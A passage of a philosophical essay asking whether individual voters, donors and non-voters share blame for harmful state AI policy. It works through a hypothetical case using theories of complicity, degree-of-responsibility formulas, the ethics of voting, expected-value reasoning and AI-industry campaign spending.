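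## Is a citizen to blame for bad AI policy?

Suppose a candidate for governor of New York promises to scrap the state's rules for reporting AI incidents, wins by 3,600 votes and keeps the promise. A year later, a fault in hospital dosing software kills 40 patients. The developer had known about the fault for months, and the old rules would have forced it to tell the state. (Or suppose the governor promised to ban software that reads medical scans, and 40 patients die of tumors it would have found. The arguments work the same way for a policy that is too strict.)

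Dana voted against the governor. Her brother voted for the governor, her neighbor stayed home, her cousin in Ohio gave the campaign $300, and a colleague with a green card could not vote. The patients' families can blame the developer and the governor, but it is less clear whether they can blame any of these five people.

People often say that laws in a democracy express the will of the people, yet they seldom resent their neighbors for voting badly. Jensen (2017), in *Are Individual Citizens Morally Responsible for Policy Outcomes?*, tries to resolve this tension using two ordinary conditions for blaming someone: they helped cause the harm, and they knew or should have known what they were doing. Jensen argues that voters in a large election usually meet neither condition, because the winner had more votes than necessary and each voter has a good excuse for thinking their own vote didn't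 matter. Defenders of the NESS test would disagree about the first condition, since they count every vote for the winner as a cause. But if Jensen is right, anyone who wants to blame Dana's brother needs another reason.

### "We did it"

In the book *Complicity*, Christopher Kutz argues that neither Kant's ethics nor consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, deals well with harms that people cause together. Kutz proposes a Complicity Principle, under which people who intentionally take part in a wrong that others commit are accountable for it, whether or not their own part made a difference. Pauer-Studer examines this principle closely in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*.

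Taking part requires what Kutz calls a participatory intention, an intention to do one's share of something a group is doing. If I buy wine and you buy cheese for our picnic, we each act for the sake of the picnic, and either of us can say afterward, "we had a picnic". A pilot in a huge bombing raid can likewise say "we destroyed the city", even if the city would have burned without his plane.

Dana's brother and cousin both meant to help elect the governor, so under Kutz's principle it doesn't matter that neither of them decided the election. But the principle still depends on what they were taking part in, and the brother can say he was helping to elect someone who would cut property taxes. Pauer-Studer points out that people who face blame tend to choose a flattering description of what they did. Kutz discusses Miriam, a pacifist whose university lab runs on Defense Department money and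 who insists she only works in the lab. Kutz answers that her work makes sense only as part of the department's project, and that she couldn't plausibly keep believing otherwise. Pauer-Studer replies that some people deceive themselves well enough to keep believing it.

Kutz's principle is even harder to apply to voters, because Dana's brother may not be deceiving himself. He had one vote to cover taxes, crime, schools and AI, and AI was the deciding issue for very few voters in 2026. The principle clearly applies to people who backed the governor because of the AI promise. If the brother knew about the promise and put up with it to get lower taxes, he accepted a risk to other people, which is a different and usually lesser fault.

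Jensen keeps much of Kutz's account but drops the requirement of a shared aim. For Jensen, a voter is responsible if he could reasonably expect his vote to be among those that bring about the result, even if other people voted the same way for opposite reasons. Dana's brother would therefore be responsible whatever he thought about AI. But Jensen also concludes that civilians who vote for an unjust war can, in some circumstances, become liable to deliberate attack, and many people would sooner reject the account than accept that conclusion.

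### Co-authors of the law

Beerbohm's *In Our Name* rejects the idea that individual citizens have almost no causal role in what their governments do. One vote rarely decides an election, but it always changes the count, and a winner with a large margin can claim a mandate. Beerbohm sees the citizens of a democracy as equal co-authors of the laws they must live under.

Beerbohm borrows two categories from criminal law. People who deliberately act together to bring about an injustice are coprincipals, like two robbers who hold up a bank. People who elect a representative who then acts unjustly are only accessories, like someone who lends the robbers a car. Voters come closest to being coprincipals when they make law directly, as they did in November's ballot measures on data centers.

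Beerbohm thinks Dana bears some responsibility for the wrong even if she votes against the governor. In his view, she didn't cause it, but she supports and benefits from the institutions that produced it. Her neighbor can become an accessory by doing nothing to reform those institutions, or by not bothering to learn what they do. Since nobody can avoid complicity completely, Beerbohm wants citizens to reduce their "complicity footprint" by protesting and working to offset the injustice.

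In a review of *In Our Name*, the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg objects that voters can't foresee or supervise enough to be accessories. They don't know which decisions their representatives will face, and they can't see most of what happens in committees and private negotiations. Even a vote that looks unjust may be part of a bargain that achieves something more important. This is a good objection in most elections. Someone voting for a senator in 2022 could hardly have predicted the 2025 vote on the AI moratorium. But the objection doesn't excuse Dana's brother, because the governor announced the policy before the election.

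Schwartzberg also worries that Beerbohm's citizens will become preoccupied with avoiding blame. A person could vote for a candidate who has perfect views on AI but no chance of winning, feel innocent, and leave everyone else with the worse of the two candidates who could win.

### Are citizens part of the state?

In the 2019 book *Not in Their Name*, the philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith denies that ordinary citizens are culpable for what their states do. Her argument is about what a state is. We treat states as agents that hold beliefs, make choices and can do wrong. To be such an agent, a group needs a way of making reasonably consistent decisions over time, even when that means departing from what most members want. A government can do this, but Lawford-Smith thinks a whole population can't. Millions of citizens may share a vague commitment to the rule of law, but not to any particular policy.

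She concludes that the state consists of the government and the people who work for it. In Australia, that is about 300,000 people. All of them share culpability for the state's wrongs, in proportion to their role and influence. In Dana's state, the governor would have the largest share, the officials who drafted the repeal would have some, and a clerk at the motor vehicle office would have very little. Dana and the other four would have none, unless they work for the state.

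The clerk is the weak point in this argument. He has no say over AI policy, and Lawford-Smith includes him because he helps carry out what the state decides. But citizens also help when they pay taxes and obey the law. Lawford-Smith answers that the clerk chose his job, whereas citizens typically have no choice about taking part in their state. That is a good reason not to blame people for paying taxes. It is a poor reason not to blame an American for a vote or a donation, since nobody made Dana's brother vote or her cousin give. (It works better in Australia, where voting is compulsory.)

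Her argument also allows us to blame people for their own acts. *Are citizens responsible for global wrongs* (2023) argues that a citizenry's collective guilt is hard to make sense of, and that we should look instead at what each person contributed. Dana's brother could then be to blame for voting for what the state did, but not for the state's doing it.

### Sharing the bill

If the families win compensation from the state, the money will come from taxes, and Dana will pay her share. Pasternak (2021), in *Who should pay for a state's wrongdoings?*, defends this without claiming that Dana is to blame. Pasternak builds on Kutz's idea of taking part, but applies it to the state as a whole rather than to one policy. Most citizens of a democracy knowingly help to keep their state running, even when they dislike what it does. They are therefore part of the "we" that acted and share the duty to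 repair the damage.

Schwenkenbecher's *Comments on Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States* uses the Iraq war to show that Pasternak's account holds even citizens who oppose a policy liable for it. In 2003, polls found that more than 90% of Spaniards opposed joining the war, but on Pasternak's account, Spain could still have made them help pay compensation. Protest doesn't exempt anyone, because people who protest against a policy usually still accept the state's authority to make policy.

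Pasternak exempts people whose participation isn't genuine. Iraqis in 1990 served in the army and attended rallies, but they did so under such repression and indoctrination that it would be unfair to charge them for the invasion of Kuwait. Citizens of a democracy can be exempt too, if they have reason to see the state as an alien force in their lives, or if it deceives them so deeply that they can't judge what they are taking part in.

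Schwenkenbecher's most serious objection is that these exemptions depend on people's attitudes, even when those attitudes are poorly founded. Suppose a few videos convince Dana's neighbor that an AI company secretly runs the state government. He feels thoroughly alienated from the state, so he seems to owe nothing, while Dana, who reads the news carefully and doesn't believe this, has to pay. A professional criminal who exploits the law without meaning to support it might also be exempt. Schwenkenbecher suggests exempting alienated people only if they have taken proper care in forming their beliefs. That would remove the neighbor's exemption but not a well-informed criminal's.

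The table applies three of these accounts to Dana and the others. It omits Lawford-Smith, who would clear all five of the state's wrong.

| Person | Kutz: accountable for taking part? | Beerbohm: complicit? | Pasternak: shares the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brother, who voted for the governor | Yes, if he meant to help bring about the policy | Yes, as an accessory | Yes |
| Neighbor, who stayed home | No | Yes, if he ignored the injustice | Yes, unless his alienation exempts him |
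| Dana, who voted against | No | Slightly, as a supporter of the institutions | Yes |
| Cousin in Ohio, who donated | Yes, on the same condition as the brother | Probably, as someone who helped the governor win | No, since he isn't a citizen of New York |
| Colleague, who had no vote | No | Hardly at all | Unclear, since she pays taxes but isn't a citizen |

Much of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish who is to blame from who has to pay. Dana can owe the families money without owing them an apology. The cousin may deserve blame, but he won't pay anything through New York's taxes.

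### How much blame?

Even if Dana's brother deserves some blame, he deserves far less than the governor. Before asking how much, we need to know whether he qualifies for any. The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees set out three conditions in a 2012 paper, *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*:

1. The person is capable of planning and of telling right from wrong.
2. What the person did was a cause of the outcome, in the sense of the NESS test.
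3. The person had a reasonable opportunity to avoid being a cause of it.

The third condition concerns the chance of being a cause, which can be very different from the chance of preventing the outcome. Dana's brother had almost no chance of keeping the governor out of office, but he could easily have avoided helping the governor win by leaving that line of the ballot blank. He can therefore meet all three conditions even if the governor won in a landslide. However, leaving the line blank would have done practically nothing for the patients, so it is unclear why they should care that he filled it in.

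These conditions don't say how much blame anyone deserves. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a measure of responsibility that comes in degrees. A person whose act was a cause of the outcome has a degree of responsibility of

1 ÷ (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have had to change before that person's act became decisive. In a vote of 6 to 5, each winning vote is already decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. In a vote of 11 to 0, five other people must switch sides before anyone's vote is decisive, so the degree is 1/6.

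| Result | Others who must switch (k) | Degree for each winning vote |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 to 0 | 5 | 1/6 |
| 99 to 1, the Senate vote against the AI moratorium | 48 | 1/49 |
| A 317-vote win, as in Minnesota's 1st district | 158 | 1/159 |
| A 3,600-vote win | 1,799 | 1/1,800 |

(A tie counts as a failure to win.)

Votes for the losing side get a responsibility score of 0, so Dana is not to blame. A donor whose money won more votes than the final margin gets 1, because the governor would have lost without it, while a $300 gift that won no votes gets 0. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), the measure roughly matches how people assign responsibility.

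Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which also depends on what a person knew or ought to have known. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The man with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. But each has a degree of blame of 1/10, the responsibility he should have expected to bear.

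The same calculation works for an election. Suppose Dana's brother thought the governor was equally likely to win by 100 votes, win by 10,000 or lose. His degree of blame is

(1/50 + 1/5,000 + 0) ÷ 3 ≈ 1/150

Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a close race. It stays at 1/150 however large the margin turns out to be.

### What the number leaves out

Chockler and Halpern say that their definitions ignore intentions and possible alternatives, and that moral judgments need both. For example, President Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima, but to judge whether he did wrong, we have to know what else he could have done. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) adds that the measure ignores how good or bad the outcomes are. So Dana's brother gets the same 1/1,800 whether the policy kills 40 people or delays a few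 parking permits.

The measure also barely distinguishes supporting the governor from staying home. Suppose 1,799 of the governor's voters had switched sides and one more had stayed home. The governor would then have won by one vote, and Dana's neighbor could have forced a tie by voting against the governor. The neighbor's abstention therefore gets a score of 1/1,801, almost exactly what the brother's vote gets. Most of us would say the brother did something worse, even if the neighbor was wrong to stay home.

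The number also isn't a share of the blame. The degrees add up to almost 2 in the 11 to 0 vote and to 6 in the 6 to 5 vote, so nobody could use them to divide up the compensation. They also fall as the majority grows, so someone who recruits 1,000 more supporters for a terrible policy makes each existing supporter less responsible. Each may have less power over the result, but it is strange to say that each is less guilty.

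*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) assigns a degree of blameworthiness to the group and smaller degrees to its members. These depend on what each member believes and how burdensome acting would be. In one version of the paper's example, the group's degree is about 0.39 and one member's is about 0.07. A member's blame can rise while the group's falls. If the group has no reliable way to prevent a bad outcome, it may matter more that one well-placed member does what she can. A legislator who alone could delay a bad AI bill might be in this position.

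Chockler and Halpern's measure is useful for comparing people who did the same thing in races with different margins, but much less useful for comparing Dana's brother with her neighbor, or either of them with the governor.

### Four excuses

Dana's brother might say that he didn't know the repeal would kill anyone. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who gives a patient a drug that turns out to be fatal. Whether the doctor is to blame depends on whether he should have known about the side effect. No voter could have known about the fault in the dosing software, but incident reports exist to expose faults of this kind, so the brother could have foreseen the type of harm without foreseeing the accident. His excuse is better if he looked into the issue and found experts divided, or if the campaign misled him, than if he never looked. How much voters have to find out before they vote is a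 separate question.

The neighbor has a better excuse if voting would have meant losing a day's pay. Few people would then blame him for staying home in a race he was very unlikely to decide. The brother can't use this excuse, since voting for the other candidate would have taken him just as long. At most he can say that finding out which candidate was better would have taken him a lot of time.

Some voters have no acceptable candidate. If both candidates had promised to scrap the reporting rules, the repeal would have happened whoever won, and it would be odd to blame the brother for it just because of which one he chose. If the other candidate would have kept the rules but was taking bribes, the brother may not need an excuse, because voting for the governor may have been the right choice. Beerbohm wouldn't excuse a voter who stayed home because both candidates were bad. But that leaves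 her to protest or work for better candidates next time, and neither helps much on election day.

Dana's colleague has the simplest excuse, because the law didn't let her vote. But that excuse covers only the vote, so she may share some blame if she donated to the governor or campaigned for the repeal. If she works for the developer and knew about the fault, she may be more to blame than any voter. People abroad who use the same software had even less say, though they can be among the victims.

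### Whom do people hold responsible?

Two studies from 2026 examined who is responsible for dealing with AI risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated how responsible different groups were for addressing 24 risks, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). In a Delphi study, experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then revise their ratings.

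For nearly all the risks, the median rating was 4 or 5 for developers of general-purpose AI and similarly high for governments, regulators and standards bodies. Members of the public and others affected by AI mostly got 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable. One expert argued that affected people have too little power to reduce the risks, and that holding them responsible could make the harm worse.

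*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States and asked them to say in their own words who should address the potential harms.

| Who should address the harms | Share of participants who named them |
|---|---|
| Regulators and government bodies | 48.9% |
| AI corporations | 46.7% |
| End users | 11.6% |
| The general public | 7.1% |

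Nearly 30% thought the work should be a joint effort. The 7% who named the general public wanted it, among other things, to hold governments and companies to account, which is roughly what Dana is trying to do. Some of the other 93% may still have thought citizens had some responsibility, because people who answer in their own words mention whatever comes to mind first.

Li and colleagues cite earlier surveys that gave different results. In one, Americans assigned more responsibility for governing AI to governments and individuals than to corporations. In another, people mostly blamed an algorithm's developers or users for the harm it caused. The answers probably depend a good deal on whether the question is about governing AI, addressing harms or blaming someone for an incident.

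Both 2026 studies were about who should deal with AI risks, which is forward-looking responsibility, and not about whether Dana's brother is to blame. Saeri and colleagues also defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, so a regulator could score highly because it has the skills to fix a problem it did nothing to create. The experts rated governments separately from the public and had no category for the voters and donors who put those governments in office.

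Even a survey that asked directly about blame would only show whom people blame. If most Americans said that voters are never to blame for bad AI policy, many of them would be excusing themselves. They might still be right, but we would have to check their reasons. Rating developers as highly responsible doesn't mean that anyone else is less responsible, since there isn't a fixed amount of responsibility to divide. The developer that hid the fault could be fully to blame for the 40 deaths, and Dana's brother could still be a little to blame for helping to scrap the rule that would have exposed it.

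## When is it wrong to vote, give or campaign?

A vote can do as much harm as good. If a vote for the better candidate is worth $1,000 to the public, a vote for the worse one costs the public $1,000. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics and Rationality of Voting* (2016) describes proofs that individual votes matter as a double-edged sword. The formula for the value of a vote and the figures for Dana's letters and her $300 all assumed that she had picked the better candidate.

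### The duty not to vote badly

Jason Brennan, whose tiny estimate of the value of a vote Barnett attacked, thinks nobody has to vote. But people who do vote must not vote badly, as Brennan (2009) argues in *Polluting the Polls*. A bad vote is one cast without sufficient reason for harmful or unjust policies, or for candidates likely to enact them. Nobody has to become a surgeon either, but surgeons have to be good at it. The argument has two premises:

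1. People should not take part in collectively harmful activities when holding back costs them little.
2. Bad voting is collectively harmful, and staying home costs little.
3. So people should not vote badly.

The first premise is meant to hold even if one bad vote does no damage. Brennan originally thought it did practically none. A five-minute drive to the polls in North Dakota imposes about two-thousandths of a cent in expected accident costs on other people, which by Brennan's old figures was vastly more than the harm of the vote. Brennan later defended the premise with the example of a firing squad of 100 people about to shoot a child. You can't stop them, and they invite you to fire the 101st shot. Most people think it would be wrong to accept, although the child will die anyway.

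If Barnett is right about the odds of casting a decisive vote, Brennan has a simpler argument that voting badly is wrong, because a bad vote in a close race does substantial expected harm. Brennan accepts this in *The Probability of Being Decisive and the Ethics of Voting* (2020). If a swing voter in New Mexico can do $50,000 of expected good by voting well, the same voter can do as much expected harm by voting badly. But this also makes it harder for Brennan to deny that well-informed people have a duty to vote.

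The members of the firing squad know they are killing a child. In an election, by contrast, Dana's brother, who fears that audits will delay new medicines, thinks he is saving patients. In *Depoliticising the Polls*, González-Ricoy (2012) objects that people vote because they disagree about which policies are harmful or unjust, so a definition of a bad vote can't assume that the matter is settled. González-Ricoy concedes that this doesn't protect people who vote in plain ignorance. The objection is a good reason not to call everyone on the other side a bad voter, but Dana can still ask whether her own reasons are good enough.

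Arvan (2011), in *People Do Not Have a Duty to Avoid Voting Badly*, disputes the second premise, arguing that staying home is easy only for someone who already knows that she would vote badly. A person whose political views are subtly wrong might need the equivalent of a university education to find out, and might lose friends by changing her mind. Arvan compares this burden with the harm from a bad policy that costs the economy $33 billion, or $110 for each of the 300 million citizens Arvan assumes (the paper says $200). Arvan seems right about subtle mistakes. But Dana can find out in a few minutes whether she knows what either candidate has said about AI, and if she doesn't, she can leave that line of the ballot blank without working out who is right.

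### Sixty percent sure

Suppose a contribution does good worth V if Dana has backed the better side, and equal harm if she has backed the worse one. If she is right with probability q, its expected value is

q × V − (1 − q) × V = (2q − 1) × V

| Chance that Dana is right (q) | Multiplier (2q − 1) | A vote worth $135 | A letter worth $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | $108 | $16 |
| 60% | 0.2 | $27 | $4 |
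| 50% | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| 40% | −0.2 | −$27 | −$4 |

(The $135 is the value of a vote in Brennan's $33 billion election with a 1 in N chance of being decisive.)

If Dana is 60% sure she is right, sending a letter has only a fifth of the expected value it would have if she were certain. If the letter costs her $5 in time and postage, she has to be at least 62.5% sure before it is worth sending. She has to be surer still if a mistake would do more harm than a success would do good. If it would do three times as much, she has to be more than 75% sure to break even. In AI policy, each side tends to think that the other side's mistake is the one that couldn't be reversed.

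If Dana knew that she was right only 40% of the time, as in the bottom row, she should vote for the other side rather than stay home, because she would then be right 60% of the time. So the people who do harm by voting are the ones who overestimate q, and they are unlikely to realize it. For example, when Brennan explained the thesis to someone who seemed a perfect example of a bad voter, that person agreed that other people shouldn't vote.

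Weather forecasters learn how accurate they are by comparing their forecasts with the next day's weather. Dana can't check her judgments about AI policy this way, because there is no record of what happens when a country bans superintelligence. She can't look up the answer either. According to RAND (2026), leading experts hold strong and diverging views about how fast AI will progress, whether that speed is desirable, what the risks are and what governments should do.

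Being right about a policy also takes several judgments in a row. To support a candidate because she wants slower AI development, Dana has to be right that slower is better, that the candidate's bill would slow things down instead of driving the work abroad, and that electing this candidate makes the bill more likely to pass. A mistake about any one of these turns help into harm, though two mistakes cancel out. If she has an independent 80% chance of being right about each, the multipliers combine:

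0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.22

That corresponds to a q of only 61%.

### Four programs for AI

Supporters of a pause or a ban on the most advanced AI point out that nobody yet knows how to make sure that a system far more capable than its makers will do what they want. If one escaped control, there might be no second chance, whereas a society that waits ten years for a technology can still have it afterward. Because competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone, supporters want an agreement that binds everyone. Critics answer that patients who die during the delay will never benefit from the technology, and that the agreement would be very hard to enforce. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, contrasts nuclear weapons, which depend on enriched uranium, with AI, which is built mainly with widely known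 techniques. The essay estimates that the best models are at most a few months ahead of publicly available ones.

Others want binding safety rules without a halt. A company that tests carefully loses time to one that doesn't, so voluntary promises are weakest when competition is strongest, and a law would put the same burden on every developer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would start with transparency laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, then use the evidence they produce to write stronger requirements. He worries that very prescriptive rules written too early could become "safety theater". Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* replies that this approach is too slow for someone who expects powerful AI within one or two years.

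One argument for light national rules is that if AI is about to bring a century of progress in a few years, as many AI executives predict, every year of delay means deaths that could have been prevented. Restrictions on developers burden people who have harmed no one, and governments seldom give up powers once they have them. Technology companies also worry about a patchwork of state laws, according to Financial Express' *AI companies pour millions into US politics ahead of mid-term elections*. A startup in Buffalo can't afford lawyers in 50 states. The worry about a single weak standard is that it would fail everywhere at once and stop states from finding out what works.

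The fourth program is Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set mostly by how fast people and organizations can change. They therefore want governments to reform institutions and build resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and recover. If AI discovers drugs faster than clinical trials can test them, for instance, they would look for ways to speed up the trials without making them less safe. They also want a broad range of defenses rather than reliance on the safety of each model, since they expect highly capable models to stay widely available. This program is useful under many different forecasts, but it is weakest against a disaster from which nobody could recover. Slow adoption also doesn't protect people from attackers, as the newsletter's essay on government intervention acknowledges,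 because attackers can do damage without waiting for organizations to change.

Much of this disagreement is about facts, especially how quickly AI will start to improve itself. Kapoor and colleagues plan to test regularly whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In their first test, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. A clear pass would strengthen the case for a pause or binding rules, but Dana would still have to decide how much risk to accept for faster cures.

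### Study, defer, compromise or abstain

Dana could try to raise q by studying. Each percentage point adds 2% of V, which is $2.70 for a vote worth $135. If she values her time at $25 an hour, an hour of reading has to make her about nine points more reliable to be worthwhile for that vote alone, and few hours of reading do that. But what she learns also improves her letters and donations. If her contributions over the next few years could do $5,000 of good in total, each point is worth $100, so an hour of reading is worthwhile if it adds a quarter of a point.

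Reading could make Dana more confident without making her more accurate. The psychologist Drew Westen showed committed Democrats and Republicans contradictory statements by well-known politicians. Both groups condemned the other party's contradictions and excused their own party's. Dana would probably learn more from two hours reading the best critics of her position than from ten hours reading people who share it.

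Deferring to experts is quicker, but Dana has to decide which ones. If she picks the expert she finds most persuasive, she may only bring back her own bias, and many of the people who know most about frontier models own shares in the companies that build them. Brennan discusses a proposal by the philosopher Thomas Christiano that citizens should choose the goals of policy and experts should choose the means. Under this proposal, engineers could tell Dana whether a company can investigate an incident within 72 hours, and she would decide how much delay a safer product is worth. But a vote for a candidate covers both goals and means, so deference helps her more with letters about particular clauses than with choosing a candidate.

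She could instead back measures that rival camps accept. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) describes views that the newsletter AI as Normal Technology shares with AI 2027, a scenario in which AI surpasses humans within a few years. These include support for transparency from developers, independent audits, a government that can track AI progress, and no unmonitored self-improvement by AI systems. The companies that signed the White House accord have also promised audits, but that is a much weaker commitment than supporting a law.

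Under the formula, a modest measure that rivals share can have a higher expected value than a bold one. Suppose a bold law would be worth $30 billion if it is the right one, and Dana is 60% sure that it is. Its expected value is $6 billion. A shared measure worth only $10 billion has an expected value of $7 billion if she is 85% sure of it. But agreement between rivals doesn't guarantee that she can be 85% sure. They could share a blind spot, and someone who wants a pause may fear that audits will make a dangerous industry look safe. A measure with wide support may also pass without Dana's help.

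The remaining option is to abstain, which Brennan thinks can be an indirect vote for the best result. If your friends know the local restaurants and you don't, you can let them choose without giving up your right to a say. Reason reports a harsher argument by the philosopher Michael Huemer, who compares an uninformed voter to someone who gives a stranger directions without knowing the way. Huemer thinks uninformed voting is worse, because the voter asks the government to force a policy on other people.

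The restaurant example works because the friends are better judges. Dana can't be sure that the people who still vote will know more than she does, and if only conscientious people follow Brennan's advice, the remaining voters may be less reliable on average. Even weak judges can improve the result. If 101 voters are each right 55% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time. Real voters follow the same news and share many of their mistakes, so the gain is smaller, but it is still a reason not to abstain merely because one is unsure. Abstaining makes most sense for a voter who can't say how the candidates differ on AI and has no other reason to prefer one.

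### When help provokes the other side

A contribution to the right side can still do harm if it provokes a bigger response from opponents. If each dollar for one side leads opponents to spend r equally effective dollars, its net value is (1 − r) dollars, which is negative when r is above 1. Public First was founded months after Leading the Future to counter it, according to Arab48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026), a summary of Sledge's investigation. Scripps News found that Leading the Future had $125 million behind it and that Public First Action had raised $80 million. If the first sum had provoked all of the second, r would be 0.64, and each of Leading the Future's dollars would have had a net effect of 36 cents. The true r is probably lower, since some of Public First's donors would have given anyway.

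The source of the money can put voters off too. Arab48 describes a Data for Progress poll of more than 3,000 likely voters, in which about three quarters said help from AI super PACs would make them less likely to support a candidate. People don't always act as they tell pollsters they would, and most voters never learn who paid for an advertisement. Still, a donor who wants to help a candidate should ask whether the candidate would want the donation made public.

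Dana's $300 gift alone won't alarm anyone, but a thousand gifts like it might. By Kagan's reasoning, she should then count her share of the expected response. Neyman applied a 10% discount to allow for that response.

Campaigning may also tie an issue to one party. Miller and colleagues report that after the midterms, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, warned technology executives that they would need to plant new forests for all the subpoenas. Such warnings may please people who already agree, but an AI law may still need Republican votes, and Republicans may resist a cause they associate with Democrats. Morris (2026) argues in *VET* that exaggerated claims about AI have polarized public discussion and threaten people's understanding of the technology. Nobody has measured how much one campaign adds to this polarization, so the risk gives Dana a reason to write accurate letters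 but little reason to stop writing them.

### Five volunteers and a confidential draft

Suppose a senator's aide shares a draft compromise with five volunteers, including Dana, and asks them to keep it private. Any of them could leak it to a reporter, which might pressure the senator into a stronger bill or destroy the deal. Each volunteer cares only about the public good and will leak the draft if that seems best.

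Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show why this arrangement is dangerous. Suppose publishing would really do harm, with a value of −1, and each volunteer's estimate of that value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that publishing would help. The chance that at least one of N people makes this mistake is

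1 − (1 − 0.16)^N

With five people, it is about 58%. This can happen even if none of them is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone. The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block something, such as a coalition letter that needs every member's signature.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The volunteers can share their reasons, vote and accept the result. If they can't talk, each can publish only if she expects most of the others would agree. Someone who acts alone can also raise her standard of evidence. In one version of the model, a group of four does best if each member acts only when her estimate of the action's value is at least 1, rather than whenever it is above 0.

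Their critics point to whistleblowers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites Bostrom and colleagues' admission in their 2016 paper that history doesn't clearly favor conformity. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the vote could sometimes include outsiders whom the decision affects. Both replies are reasonable, but the second matters more for AI. If employees at one company were hiding a dangerous fault, a vote among them would be a poor test of whether to reveal it.

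The unilateralist's curse applies to leaks, publicity stunts and donors who can start a super PAC alone. It doesn't apply to an ordinary vote or letter, because one voter who is too optimistic about a law can't impose it alone, which is why elections are one of the remedies for the curse.

### Millions from the AI industry

Some contributions may be wrong even if the donor is certainly right about AI. The argument from political equality runs as follows:

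1. Citizens should have roughly equal opportunities to influence the laws they live under.
2. A donor who gives millions gains influence that most citizens could never have.
3. So such a gift wrongs other citizens, even when it supports a good law.

The largest political donations in 2026 were far beyond the means of ordinary citizens. Miller and colleagues report $116 million from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $50 million from OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, most of it for Republicans. On the other side of the AI dispute, Anthropic gave half of Public First Action's $80 million, though Arab48 notes that the company barred the linked nonprofit from using some of its money on elections. Amodei personally gave $1 million. Al Olszewski lost a Republican primary in Montana by 30 points after a super PAC backed by Brockman spent $877,000 to help his opponent.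 In *"I got crushed"* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), he said that a grassroots candidate had no way to compete.

The argument is about opportunity, so it applies even to big donors who lose, as they often do. Elon Musk spent about $224 million on Republicans in Texas, and although Democrats won nearly all the statewide races, he still had a huge advantage. The argument's first premise is more open to dispute. Newspaper owners and famous actors also have more influence than Dana, and few people think they should keep quiet about politics. A defender of the argument can answer that actors have to persuade people in public, whereas some donors to the AI groups remain anonymous.

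Many of these donors also have a conflict of interest. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes the super PACs with ties to OpenAI and Andreessen's firm as trying to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Such rules could cost the donors money. Anthropic's support for stricter rules doesn't prove that it is disinterested, since a large developer can afford audits that might ruin a small rival. A conflict of interest gives donors a reason to trust their own judgment less, which means a lower q, and gives everyone else a reason to check their arguments, but it doesn't show that either side is wrong.

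Large donors can reply that if only one side holds back, the other side is left unopposed. Brennan's principle partly supports them, because it requires restraint only when restraint requires little sacrifice, and he excuses people whose restraint would merely let others exploit them. If one network has $125 million and the other disbands out of respect for equality, one set of rich donors remains instead of two, and ordinary citizens still don't have an equal say.

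This argument is a good reply to a demand for one side alone to hold back, but it justifies only enough spending to offset the other side. It is strongest for donors who would accept a limit on both sides. Each side can also claim to be the one responding. And even when the two networks cancel out each other's influence on AI policy, their spending leaves a candidate like Olszewski, or a cause with no rich supporters, worse off than before.

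Neither the argument nor the reply has much force for Dana. Matching the money behind Leading the Future would take about 417,000 donations of $300, and federal law stops anyone from giving a candidate more than $3,500 per election. That limit doesn't remove inequality altogether. Many Americans can't spare $300, and employees of Anthropic, which had a stake in the issue, made 56 contributions to Bores that averaged more than $3,300.

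Dana's gift would also raise a question of equality, because she lives in Buffalo and Bores was running in Manhattan. A Manhattan voter might fairly object to outsiders helping to choose her representative. Dana can answer that the winner will vote on laws that bind her too. That is a good answer for AI bills, but every rich donor outside the district could say the same. The legal limit on Dana's gift therefore justifies it better than her stake in the result does.

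## How much must one person do?

Dana has $300 and about 72 free hours a year. If she has some duty to use them for better AI policy, she still needs to know whether she may stop after one vote and two letters or must also give up restaurant meals and evenings with her children. Philosophers have mostly debated this question using the example of famine relief, since Peter Singer wrote about it in 1972.

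### A shallow pond and a fair share

Singer imagines that you come across a child drowning in a shallow pond. You can easily pull the child out, but you will ruin your new shoes. You obviously have to save the child. Singer explains this with a general principle: if we can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to. He concludes that spending $100 on dinner when an aid agency could use the money is as wrong as leaving the child to drown.

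If that is right, Dana has to keep giving money or time beyond her $300 until giving more would mean sacrificing something about as important as what it would achieve. She might be justified in stopping to protect time with her children, but not to keep a streaming subscription.

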